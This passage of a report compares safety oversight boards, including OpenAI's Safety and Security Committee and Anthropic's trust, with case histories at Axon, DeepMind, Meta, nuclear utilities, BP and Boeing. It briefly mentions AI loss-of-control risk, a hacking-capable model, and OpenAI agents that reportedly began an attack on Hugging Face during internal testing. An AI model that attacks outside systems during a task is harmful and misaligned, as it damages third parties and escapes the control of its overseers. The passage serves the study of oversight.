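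Directors who serve only on the foundation's board have fewer such ties, but the foundation also has a financial interest in rapid growth. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that the foundation will receive additional shares in the company if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. The effect on any one launch is probably small, since a delay of a few weeks hardly matters over 15 years. A serious accident, however, could matter a great deal over that period.

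The evidence on staff is weaker than the evidence on board membership, because outsiders can check who sits on which board, but the finding about staff rests on a lack of announcements. OpenAI may be lending employees to the SSC under its unpublished services agreement with the foundation. The coalition allows for this by rating the company "potentially noncompliant" on resources. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the assessment point by point. It could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of people who work for the SSC.

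OpenAI soon dealt with one of the complaints. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the SSC and be a director of the foundation only. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He kept his post as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but agreed to take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in the evaluation of any company's models.

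Christiano was an unusually critical appointee. In a statement on his appointment, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members and OpenAI's leaders took the problem, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's safety practices.

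*OpenAI Report Card* gives the appointment less credit. It notes that the appointment did no more than the agreement required, about six weeks before the deadline, and that OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. This describes the formal change fairly but misses some of what Christiano could add. He can question a technical safety argument himself instead of depending on the staff who wrote it. He is also publicly known for worrying about loss of control, so his resignation in protest would embarrass OpenAI. That may give him more influence than his single vote, if he is willing to resign and free to explain why.

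OpenAI's annual report on its mission could resolve some of this uncertainty. The agreement requires the company to publish one at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover when and how the SSC had used its powers, how it had learned of safety incidents, and what money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology it had. The coalition wanted figures for these resources so that outsiders could track them from year to year.

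### What Anthropic's trustees have done

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have fewer documented actions than the SSC. Most are appointments, such as that of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director in 2025. The trustees were slower to fill the board seat that opened in May 2026.

In the best-known case of influence on a launch, the trustees reportedly advised Anthropic in 2026 on limiting the release of Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Kobie notes that Anthropic at first gave access only to approved organisations. In June the company released a safer version more widely, and one of its product managers told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual.

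The outcome could mean that the trustees advised caution and the managers listened, or that the managers had already decided to restrict the model and the trustees agreed. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic planned before it consulted the trustees. The episode is also weak evidence of the trustees' real authority because Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be cautious. A cyberattack carried out with a newly released model would have damaged its business as well as the victims.

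A disagreement between the trustees and managers over something the trustees wanted would be a clearer test, but none has become public. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training. This might have been such a case, but no objection from the trustees is publicly known. They may have thought the change sensible, objected in private and lost, or not examined it closely.

### Why refusals are hard to interpret

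There are few cases in which a board said no. Outsiders can learn little from the number, because it depends on which models managers submit as well as on the board's judgement.

In a hypothetical comparison, two companies each submit 20 models to their boards. At the first, managers expect close scrutiny, so only 5% of the models they submit are dangerous, and the board stops 80% of those. At the second, managers expect little scrutiny, so 20% of the models are dangerous, and the board stops 20% of those. Neither board blocks any safe models.

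| | Strict board | Idle board |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models submitted | 1 | 4 |
| Expected refusals | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Expected dangerous releases | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Chance of no refusals at all | 44% | 44% |

The second company releases 16 times as many dangerous models, but each model has a 4% chance of being refused at either company. The chance of no refusals in 20 models is therefore 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, at both, so counting refusals can't distinguish the boards in this example. Real cases will rarely balance so exactly, but outsiders don't know how many of the submitted models were dangerous, so they can't correct for it.

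If secrecy kept three-quarters of refusals from the public, the chance that outsiders would see none would rise to about 82% at both companies. The lack of reported delays as of early 2026 was therefore weak evidence that the SSC had never delayed a model. Its two formal requests became public only because of an unrelated lawsuit.

The refusals that become public are also a biased sample. A company can hardly hide the cancellation of a model that customers expect within days, and it may want credit for its caution. It has less reason to announce that a committee delayed an unannounced model after finding a mistake in its safety tests. Public cases will therefore tend to be dramatic ones that make the company look responsible, while routine corrections, which may be better evidence that a board is working, stay hidden.

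The changes a board brings about would be more useful evidence. If the SSC's requests for data led OpenAI to run a test it had omitted, or to add a safeguard, the committee made a difference even if the launch went ahead on time. Kolter's remark that questions caused many delays is therefore at least as interesting as his two formal requests, though without examples nobody can tell whether the questions improved the models. Later problems with models that a board has approved are also informative. The UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra would count against the SSC if it had reviewed the model and had not asked for similar tests. The Hugging Face incident counts against OpenAI's oversight as a whole, but the SSC's share of the blame depends on what it had been told by early July.

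## Case histories: outside boards at technology companies

Google, the police supplier Axon, DeepMind and Meta have invited outsiders to judge sensitive work, and three of their four boards have since closed. The outcomes are easier to trace than those at OpenAI or Anthropic because members spoke freely and some published reports. Because these are famous cases rather than a representative sample, they can't show how often outside boards succeed. The boards also differ in too many ways to attribute an outcome to any single feature. They can still disprove a general claim, such as that advice never matters without a veto.

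### Google's council

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult subjects such as face recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

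Google employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her comments about transgender people. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. Business Insider reported that another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying the council wasn't "the right forum" for him. Google closed the council, which had never met, on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

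The AI researcher Joanna Bryson was a member of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which Google cancelled before its first meeting. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she writes that the members were to spend that whole meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's proposed policy on face recognition. She thinks the public lost a useful check, but stresses that Google never intended the council to control its decisions.

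The council therefore provides little evidence about whether Google would have taken advice, but it illustrates how much depends on appointments. Google's managers chose every member, so employees who disliked a choice blamed the managers, who could end the dispute by closing the council. A separate formation committee, an option Schuett and colleagues discuss, might have made the choices easier to defend.

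### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board could only advise, but in 2019 the board's first report concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon held off on adding it. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). He also mentioned technical limitations, which gave Axon a practical reason to wait.

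Members later credited the board with other changes. Axon withdrew a software tool that collected social media data, for example, and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. Members also valued being able to warn lawmakers and the public about technology that Axon was still planning.

Axon twice asked its AI ethics board about a trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority opposed it both times, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. The second vote, in May 2022, was 8–4 against. Under that proposal, police would have used the drones only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also specified controls for the trial and began work on a public report.

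On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan. Axon would station the drones in schools and other public places, along with live-streaming cameras. The board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

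Axon halted the plan that Sunday, 5 June. The next day, nine of the twelve members announced that they were resigning, in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Only eight members had voted against the limited trial, so at least one of the nine had supported it and then lost trust in Axon because of the school plan or the way the company announced it.

Axon replaced the board with a council that comments on a limited number of products from a racial equity perspective. It also bought a maker of military drones. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people. Smith called this "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, but Friedman objected that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate or expert scrutiny, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. The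 board's 2019 advice had helped delay the technology for six years.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In February 2016, DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, opened a health division and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with kidney injuries. To test it, DeepMind had already received identifiable records of 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust.

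DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman picked the reviewers himself, though he had never worked with any of them. They were unpaid, but they had a great deal of freedom:

- They signed no non-disclosure agreements and could talk to journalists whenever they wanted.
- They saw DeepMind's contracts without redactions.
- They had £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, whom they could hire without the company's approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.
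- Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

For its first report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) hired security specialists, who found ten minor weaknesses and one moderate one. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the patient records. The lawyer found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its agreement with the hospital, and concluded that the hospital was legally responsible for the data. The day before the report came out, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law. The panel had no authority to examine the hospital's conduct, where the most serious failure occurred.

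In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked whether DeepMind had followed its earlier advice. DeepMind had dealt with the security weaknesses, continued to publish its hospital contracts and greatly expanded its work with patients, but it still hadn't explained its business model or its relationship with Google clearly enough. Most of the changes were inexpensive and didn't conflict with the company's plans. DeepMind and the Royal Free had made a more difficult change before the panel published anything, replacing their original data agreement in response to press criticism that followed an April 2016 article in *New Scientist*.

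The reviewers also accepted new terms in 2018. They would receive £6,157 a year, because unpaid work had proved unsustainable. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and the panel would give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything other than its annual report. Each term had a sensible purpose, but together they made the panel more dependent on DeepMind.

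In their second report, the reviewers also asked of DeepMind's voluntary promises, "could this all be ended?" They worried that new managers, or Google's parent company Alphabet, might abandon the promises, and urged DeepMind to find a way to make them last. Five months later, in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018), DeepMind's leaders announced that the Streams team would move to Google. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind confirmed that the panel would close because it focused too much on Britain to suit an international business. But the data protection regulator expected the measures from its own audits to stay in place after the move.

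### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board judges whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. The company must obey the board's rulings on individual posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the board overruled Meta's decision to keep a fake video online, because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

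The Oversight Board's recommendations on Meta's general policies aren't binding. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% were implemented, in progress or work Meta said it already did. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* described a similar figure as "implemented about 75%". That overstates the board's effect, because work in progress may stall and work Meta was already doing isn't evidence of the board's influence.

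Meta's own list for the second half of 2025 is more informative. It covers 89 recommendations:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 14% |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 23% |
| **Total** | **21** | **49** | **17** | **2** | **24%** |

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations in all (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). The shorter list apparently leaves out those that Meta had closed earlier, so 24% understates the share it has ever carried out. The differences between subjects may mean that Meta finds it easier to publish more information than to change its rules, although some of the policy recommendations may simply be newer.

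Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given. This protects the board from sudden closure, but Meta can still stop giving more, and the board could gradually run out of money. Meta cut the board's funding in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, according to Techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). The extra $13 million keeps the board running through 2028, but its future after that is uncertain.

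Despite this uncertainty, the board's co-chairs publicly criticised Meta in October 2026 for removing an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and for restricting advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president during his election campaign. They argued that Meta's safeguards should have caught the first mistake, according to Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

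Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a board that blocked a launch. Restoring or deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing, but delaying a model could cost its developer months of sales.

### Why managers followed some advice

| Board | Who chose the members | What it learned | What it could bind | Who paid | What became of it |
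|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Nothing, because it never met | Nothing | No independent fund known | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's board | Axon | Products and some future plans | Nothing | No independent fund known | Nine of twelve members resigned, and Axon replaced it |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Suleyman | Full contracts and security systems | Nothing | DeepMind, with the panel in control of spending | DeepMind closed it after almost three years |
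| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs | Details of disputed cases and Meta's answers to questions | Decisions on individual posts | Meta, through a trust | Still active, with money through 2028 |

Axon's board and DeepMind Health's reviewers both changed company decisions without binding authority. Both examined specific products and could publish their conclusions. The reviewers also checked a year later what DeepMind had done, which made it harder for the company to welcome their advice without acting on it.

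Axon's two decisions make the best comparison because the company, its chief executive and the board's lack of formal power were the same in both. In 2019 the technology had problems, so Axon gave up little by waiting. In 2022 Smith believed that the drones could save lives and wanted to make them part of the public debate on school shootings, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). That time, he was willing to break a promise to consult the board.

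Two decisions are too few to prove a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that a board's advice works best when the company gives up little by following it. If so, outside boards would have a serious weakness at frontier developers, where their advice matters most just before a valuable launch.

### Is resignation an advisory board's only power?

Resigning in public may appear to be the only real power of a board that can't veto anything. Axon is an unclear example of that power because it halted its drone plan the day before the members published their letter, though news reports often mentioned the resignations and the halt together. The threat of resignations may have influenced Smith if he knew about it, but so may the public reaction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2022), a digital rights group with a lawyer among the nine members who resigned, thanked both the board members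 and the people who had protested on social media.

The earlier cases also count against the claim. Axon held back face recognition after its board issued a report, without any resignations, and DeepMind's reviewers also got results by reporting rather than resigning. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council may have hastened the council's closure, but it did not change any product.

Board members who resign also lose access to the company. Axon's former members no longer saw its plans early, and when the company returned to face recognition, Friedman could object only from outside. If a board resigns, the company can replace it with a weaker one, whereas NASA's safety panel survived the resignation of all its members in 2003 because it existed by statute.

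Even the possibility of a public resignation may give members influence, as with Christiano at OpenAI. DeepMind's reviewers were free to explain their reasons for leaving, but a member of a confidential committee may not be. An unexplained resignation gives directors, lawmakers and the public very little to act on.

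## Case histories: safety boards inside nuclear, oil and aircraft companies

Nuclear utilities, BP and Boeing have all given safety reviewers direct access to executives or directors, so that warnings could reach someone with the power to act. Investigators mostly examined these companies after something went wrong, so the cases are better evidence of how reviews fail than of how often they succeed.

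### Review committees at nuclear utilities

American nuclear plants have traditionally had two internal safety review committees. One consists of the plant's managers and advises the head of the site. The other, often called a nuclear review board, sits outside the plant and reports to a senior company executive. It reviews plant changes, rule violations and audit results. Its members have often been company managers too, although some utilities also appoint outside specialists.

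These committees depend partly on the company's internal auditors, whom federal law requires as part of a plant's quality assurance programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, followed ten plants between November 1996 and January 1998 and found that the auditors had identified none of more than 200 reported problems. Plant workers or federal inspectors found some of the problems, and others became obvious when equipment broke. The sample is small and the group chose the plants itself, but a review board that relied on those audits would have had a far too favourable picture of its plant.

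### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry create a body to raise its standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal (2010). The utilities oversee INPO but gave it the authority to pressure any one of them. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, attributes this unusual arrangement to the industry's recognition that one utility's actions affect all the others. Another serious accident might have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

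INPO's method combines inspection with growing pressure on the people in charge:

1. A team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities visits a plant and watches people work.
2. INPO presents the problems to the utility's chief executive at an "exit meeting" and grades the plant. In the 1980s the lowest grade was 5.
3. Plants with poor grades receive extra visits, and their next full evaluation comes sooner.
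4. If the problems continue, INPO can take them to the company's board of directors. Its pressure has led to changes of leadership and can lead to a shutdown.

The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance and how much cover it can get, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS. INPO keeps its reports confidential. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

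The industry's performance improved in the following decades. In 1980, American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because its protective systems detected something abnormal. By the early 2000s, output had reached about 90%, and automatic shutdowns had fallen below one a year.

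INPO can't take all the credit for this. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, also credits the NRC and its focus on the largest risks. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. It also introduced a new system for overseeing plants in 2000, described in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) by GAO, Congress's audit agency, but that came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s and 1990s. Operators gained experience over those decades, and owners had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. INPO evaluated the whole industry, so there is no comparison group of similar American plants without it.

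### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, are unusually well documented. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a private letter to a committee of directors at the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The utility's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC at INPO's request (Austin, 1988).

| Date | INPO's finding or action | Who heard | Response |
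|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Declining performance | Chief executive and chief operating officer | An improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | Grade 5 | The same two executives | Defensiveness at the exit meeting |
| October 1986 | Grade 4, a slight improvement | Senior executives | A reorganisation |
| August 1987 | Warning that improvements probably wouldn't last | Committee of directors | The chief operating officer disputed the findings |
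| September 1987 | Grade 5 again | Chief executive | Another reorganisation |
| January 1988 | Letter with three years of evidence | Every director; copies requested for the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners | The president resigned about three weeks later |

The warnings to the two top executives did not prevent a breakdown. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. They had tried telling the utility's managers first. INPO had criticised the supervision of shift crews for more than two years, but it apparently didn't know that operators were sleeping.

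Even after the shutdown, bad news became milder on its way up the company. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that consultants had found the problems were unique to the plant. The next day, the consultancy's president told Pate that the problems came from the company's head office, and that he had clearly told its top executives this weeks earlier. Pate thought senior managers were unable or unwilling to face the problem, but he did not accuse anyone of lying. When INPO presented its findings that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

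The company had interviewed plant staff about the sleeping but had never written an analysis of the interviews, and at first it refused to let INPO see the records. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and in December an INPO manager read a stack of documents seven inches thick. One witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others reported video games, rubber band fights and a crew who threw out an inspector and laughed about it afterwards.

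In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a corporate culture in which managers played down or ignored problems. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a local campaign group. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) shows that by April the company had a new chief executive, who accepted that the shutdown had been necessary. The NRC allowed the plant to restart a year later. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

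The timing suggests that the letter contributed to the change of leadership, but Philadelphia Electric was already under heavy pressure. The plant had been idle for more than nine months, and the NRC had rejected the claim that the head office was blameless. Austin wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues" and that the company was already looking for an outsider to run its nuclear business. INPO probably sped up a change that the shutdown had made hard to avoid. Its earlier warnings to the chief executive alone had not achieved this.

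In his letter, Pate also gave a reason to be cautious about adding more boards. Philadelphia Electric planned to put quality inspectors on every shift, expand its Nuclear Review Board, hire advisers for a new committee of directors, and hold meetings to coordinate the independent reviewers. Pate thought some of these measures were necessary but that together they were excessive. They would suggest that senior managers didn't trust the people running the plant, who might then feel less responsible for its safety. Schuett and colleagues have a similar concern about teams at AI companies that come to rely on an ethics board.

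He cited the General Electric engineers, arguing that the operators had resented these outsiders and probably behaved worse because of them. That may be true, but the engineers also exposed the problem when the plant's own supervisors had tolerated it. This is a reason to give outsiders somewhere to report, so that they can do more than advise the managers who hired them.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, during a shutdown for inspection, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid, about six inches thick, of its reactor at Davis-Besse, Ohio. Boric acid in the reactor's cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten into the steel, and one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment had nearly failed. GAO (2004) called this the country's most serious nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements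 Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the corrosion caused no problems while the reactor was running, so statistics such as the number of automatic shutdowns would not have revealed it.

Signs had been visible during the refuelling shutdown in 2000, when staff showed the NRC's inspector at the plant a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. In late 2001 the NRC prepared an order to close the reactor by 31 December for an inspection. FirstEnergy resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

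*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded the damage was preventable. The company had not made sure that safety problems received proper attention, and the company, the NRC and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* adds that the plant had not properly carried out its programme to control boric acid corrosion, and that the NRC had not adequately checked whether plants were keeping such commitments.

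Davis-Besse had its own managers and corrective action programme, a corporate review board, evaluations by INPO and a federal inspector on site. If four reviewers worked independently and each caught 70% of serious problems, together they would miss fewer than one in a hundred. But if all four relied on the plant's assurance that it was keeping the reactor lid clean, one false assurance could mislead them all.

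For its *Root Cause Analysis Report*, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, asked a member of the company's own review board and an INPO representative to assess its managers' decisions. Both knew the industry well, but they belonged to organisations that had failed to catch the problem. FENOC's August 2002 presentation, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, listed management oversight and the corrective action programme among the root causes. The NRC's task force also criticised its own organisation, making 51 recommendations to the NRC, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Senior reviewers endorsed all but two of them.

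### BP after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to DOE (2007). Two more accidents there that summer forced nearby residents to take shelter, as Merritt recounts in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. Merritt chaired the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents but can't order companies to change. In August 2005 the CSB issued its first urgent recommendation, which asked BP's directors to convene an independent panel to examine how the company managed refinery safety and report to its workforce and the public.

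BP agreed to and paid for an 11-member panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, with a budget for its own staff and experts and broad access to documents. In January 2007 the panel published its report on BP's five American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Its main finding concerned the difference between personal safety, which means preventing common injuries such as falls, and process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. CBS News quoted the panel as saying that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" falling injury rates as evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

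BP's leaders could therefore have read every safety report they received and still missed the main danger. According to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007), the panel also found that the company's most senior leaders did not lead effectively on process safety. An AI developer's directors could make a similar mistake if they took a falling rate of everyday chatbot errors as evidence that the risk of a catastrophe was falling too.

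The panel made ten recommendations and asked for an independent expert to check BP's progress for at least five years. BP appointed one of the panel's members, Duane Wilson, a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips. He reported to the chair of the board's safety, ethics and environment committee, which was to publish a report based on his assessment, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*. Like DeepMind Health's reviewers, he stayed long enough to check whether the company did what it had promised.

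This arrangement seems to have changed how BP's directors worked. When CSB (2016) closed one of its recommendations to them, it recorded that the committee regularly monitored process safety, using both counts of past accidents and indicators that could warn of future ones. BP had also added several directors with relevant experience. These improvements in oversight should make accidents less likely, but they don't prove that the refineries became safer.

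Wilson's remit covered only the American refineries. On 20 April 2010, during his term, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and led to the worst offshore oil spill in American history. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. Three years earlier, the Baker panel had warned BP against taking comfort in this kind of statistic, but its investigation was about refineries. Even before the blowout, BP's directors could have seen that the lesson might apply to drilling and asked for a similar review.

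The federal commission on the spill considered an oil-industry version of INPO. Pate and INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, testified to the commission in August 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, stressed that such a body would supplement strong federal regulation. After the commission recommended one in January 2011, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, said it was creating a deepwater safety programme with independent auditors (NEI, 2011). INPO's authority was harder to copy because oil companies, like frontier AI developers, compete directly. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they gave up little by showing each other their weaknesses.

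### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing's board had several committees at the time, but none was responsible for aircraft safety. The board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019.

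Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Under the Caremark doctrine, directors can be personally liable to the company if they make no good-faith effort to monitor its central risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no regular process for discussing safety and did not require managers to report safety problems to it. On 7 September 2021, the court allowed the main claims to proceed. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Boeing* that this was one of several recent cases in which the court had accepted that independent directors might be liable for failing to oversee product safety.

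The ruling gives directors a personal reason to ask about safety before an accident. It would also matter to the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware companies too, because dangerous models are plausibly among their central risks. But the court decided only whether the case could proceed, so it assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the parties settled before trial. The doctrine is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only a genuine attempt at oversight, even if the oversight is poor. Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, and accident victims can't use them to enforce the duty.

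Boeing's safety committee had existed for more than four years when, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that factory workers had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets but hadn't completed the required paperwork. No specialist was on duty when other workers closed it the next day, and they left out the four bolts that should have secured it. Nobody inspected the work because there was no record of it.

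Boeing did not reliably notice when bolts were missing. Directors can't check bolts themselves, but they can ask whether the company reliably catches such mistakes. The NTSB concluded in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. It also found that the problems with removing parts were "repetitive and systemic" and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hadn't made Boeing fix them. Either the committee knew of these problems and hadn't got them solved, or its access to Boeing's most senior safety officers had not brought it the information it needed.

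An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes was finishing its work when the accident happened. Its members had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* described a disconnect over safety between senior managers and the rest of the company. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, including staff who approved parts of Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised to protect these staff, but managers could still punish them through their pay or put them first in line for unpaid leave. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

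The committee's current rules address several of these weaknesses. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) requires at least three members, all independent directors. Two senior officers must ensure that every meeting covers significant safety events since the last one, in enough detail for the directors to understand management's judgement. The chief engineer, the chief safety officer and others can speak to the committee in private. The committee reviews reports from employees twice a year, can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense, and advises on the choice of ombudsperson for the staff who do approvals on the FAA's behalf. It also comments on the safety part of the chief executive's performance review, which can affect his pay.

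The committee makes recommendations to the full board, which can remove committee members at any time. Its charter doesn't give it the power to stop production or ground an aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with improving safety but thought the company had more to do, according to OPB (2025). She also said that "an accident like this only happens when there are multiple system failures".

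### When direct access changed conduct

The two halves of the Peach Bottom case make a useful comparison because the plant, the utility and INPO were the same throughout. From 1984 to 1986, INPO presented its evidence to the chief executive, who made changes that didn't last. In 1987 and 1988 it bypassed him and went to the directors, and the company's leadership changed. By then the NRC had closed the plant, which made ignoring INPO much more expensive, so the case doesn't show whether access to the directors would have been enough on its own. But it suggests that access to the chief executive is a weak protection when the chief executive is part of the problem.

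INPO could contradict the company's account because its teams had watched people work and read the original interviews. Boeing's committee had direct access to senior officers, but those officers relied on a safety system that did not detect missing paperwork. A committee at an AI developer would have the same problem if it met the head of safety every month but never sent anyone to look at the tests.

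Reviewers also had more influence when they stayed involved. INPO returned to check whether repairs had worked, and Wilson had years to follow BP's progress. A company can easily accept a recommendation and then reorganise without changing anything important, as Philadelphia Electric did. A chief executive is less likely to get away with this if the same reviewers return and can compare the plant with what they saw before.

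A safety review doesn't help when the danger lies outside the reviewers' remit. BP's arrangement provided strong oversight of refineries but didn't cover drilling. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a board that examines public launches carefully but has no role in internal testing, where OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Part-time directors with a broad remit can't examine everything closely, but they can at least keep a list of the company's dangerous activities and make sure someone independent of the managers in charge checks each one.

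## Case histories: statutory boards that report to legislatures

Safety reviewers at the nuclear, oil and aircraft companies could usually report no higher than the board of directors. Congress has given three federal boards a way to report outside the organisations they review, to lawmakers or the public, but none of the three can stop the work it examines.

| Board | What it reviews | Who picks its members | Who receives its findings | What it can compel |
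|---|---|---|---|---|
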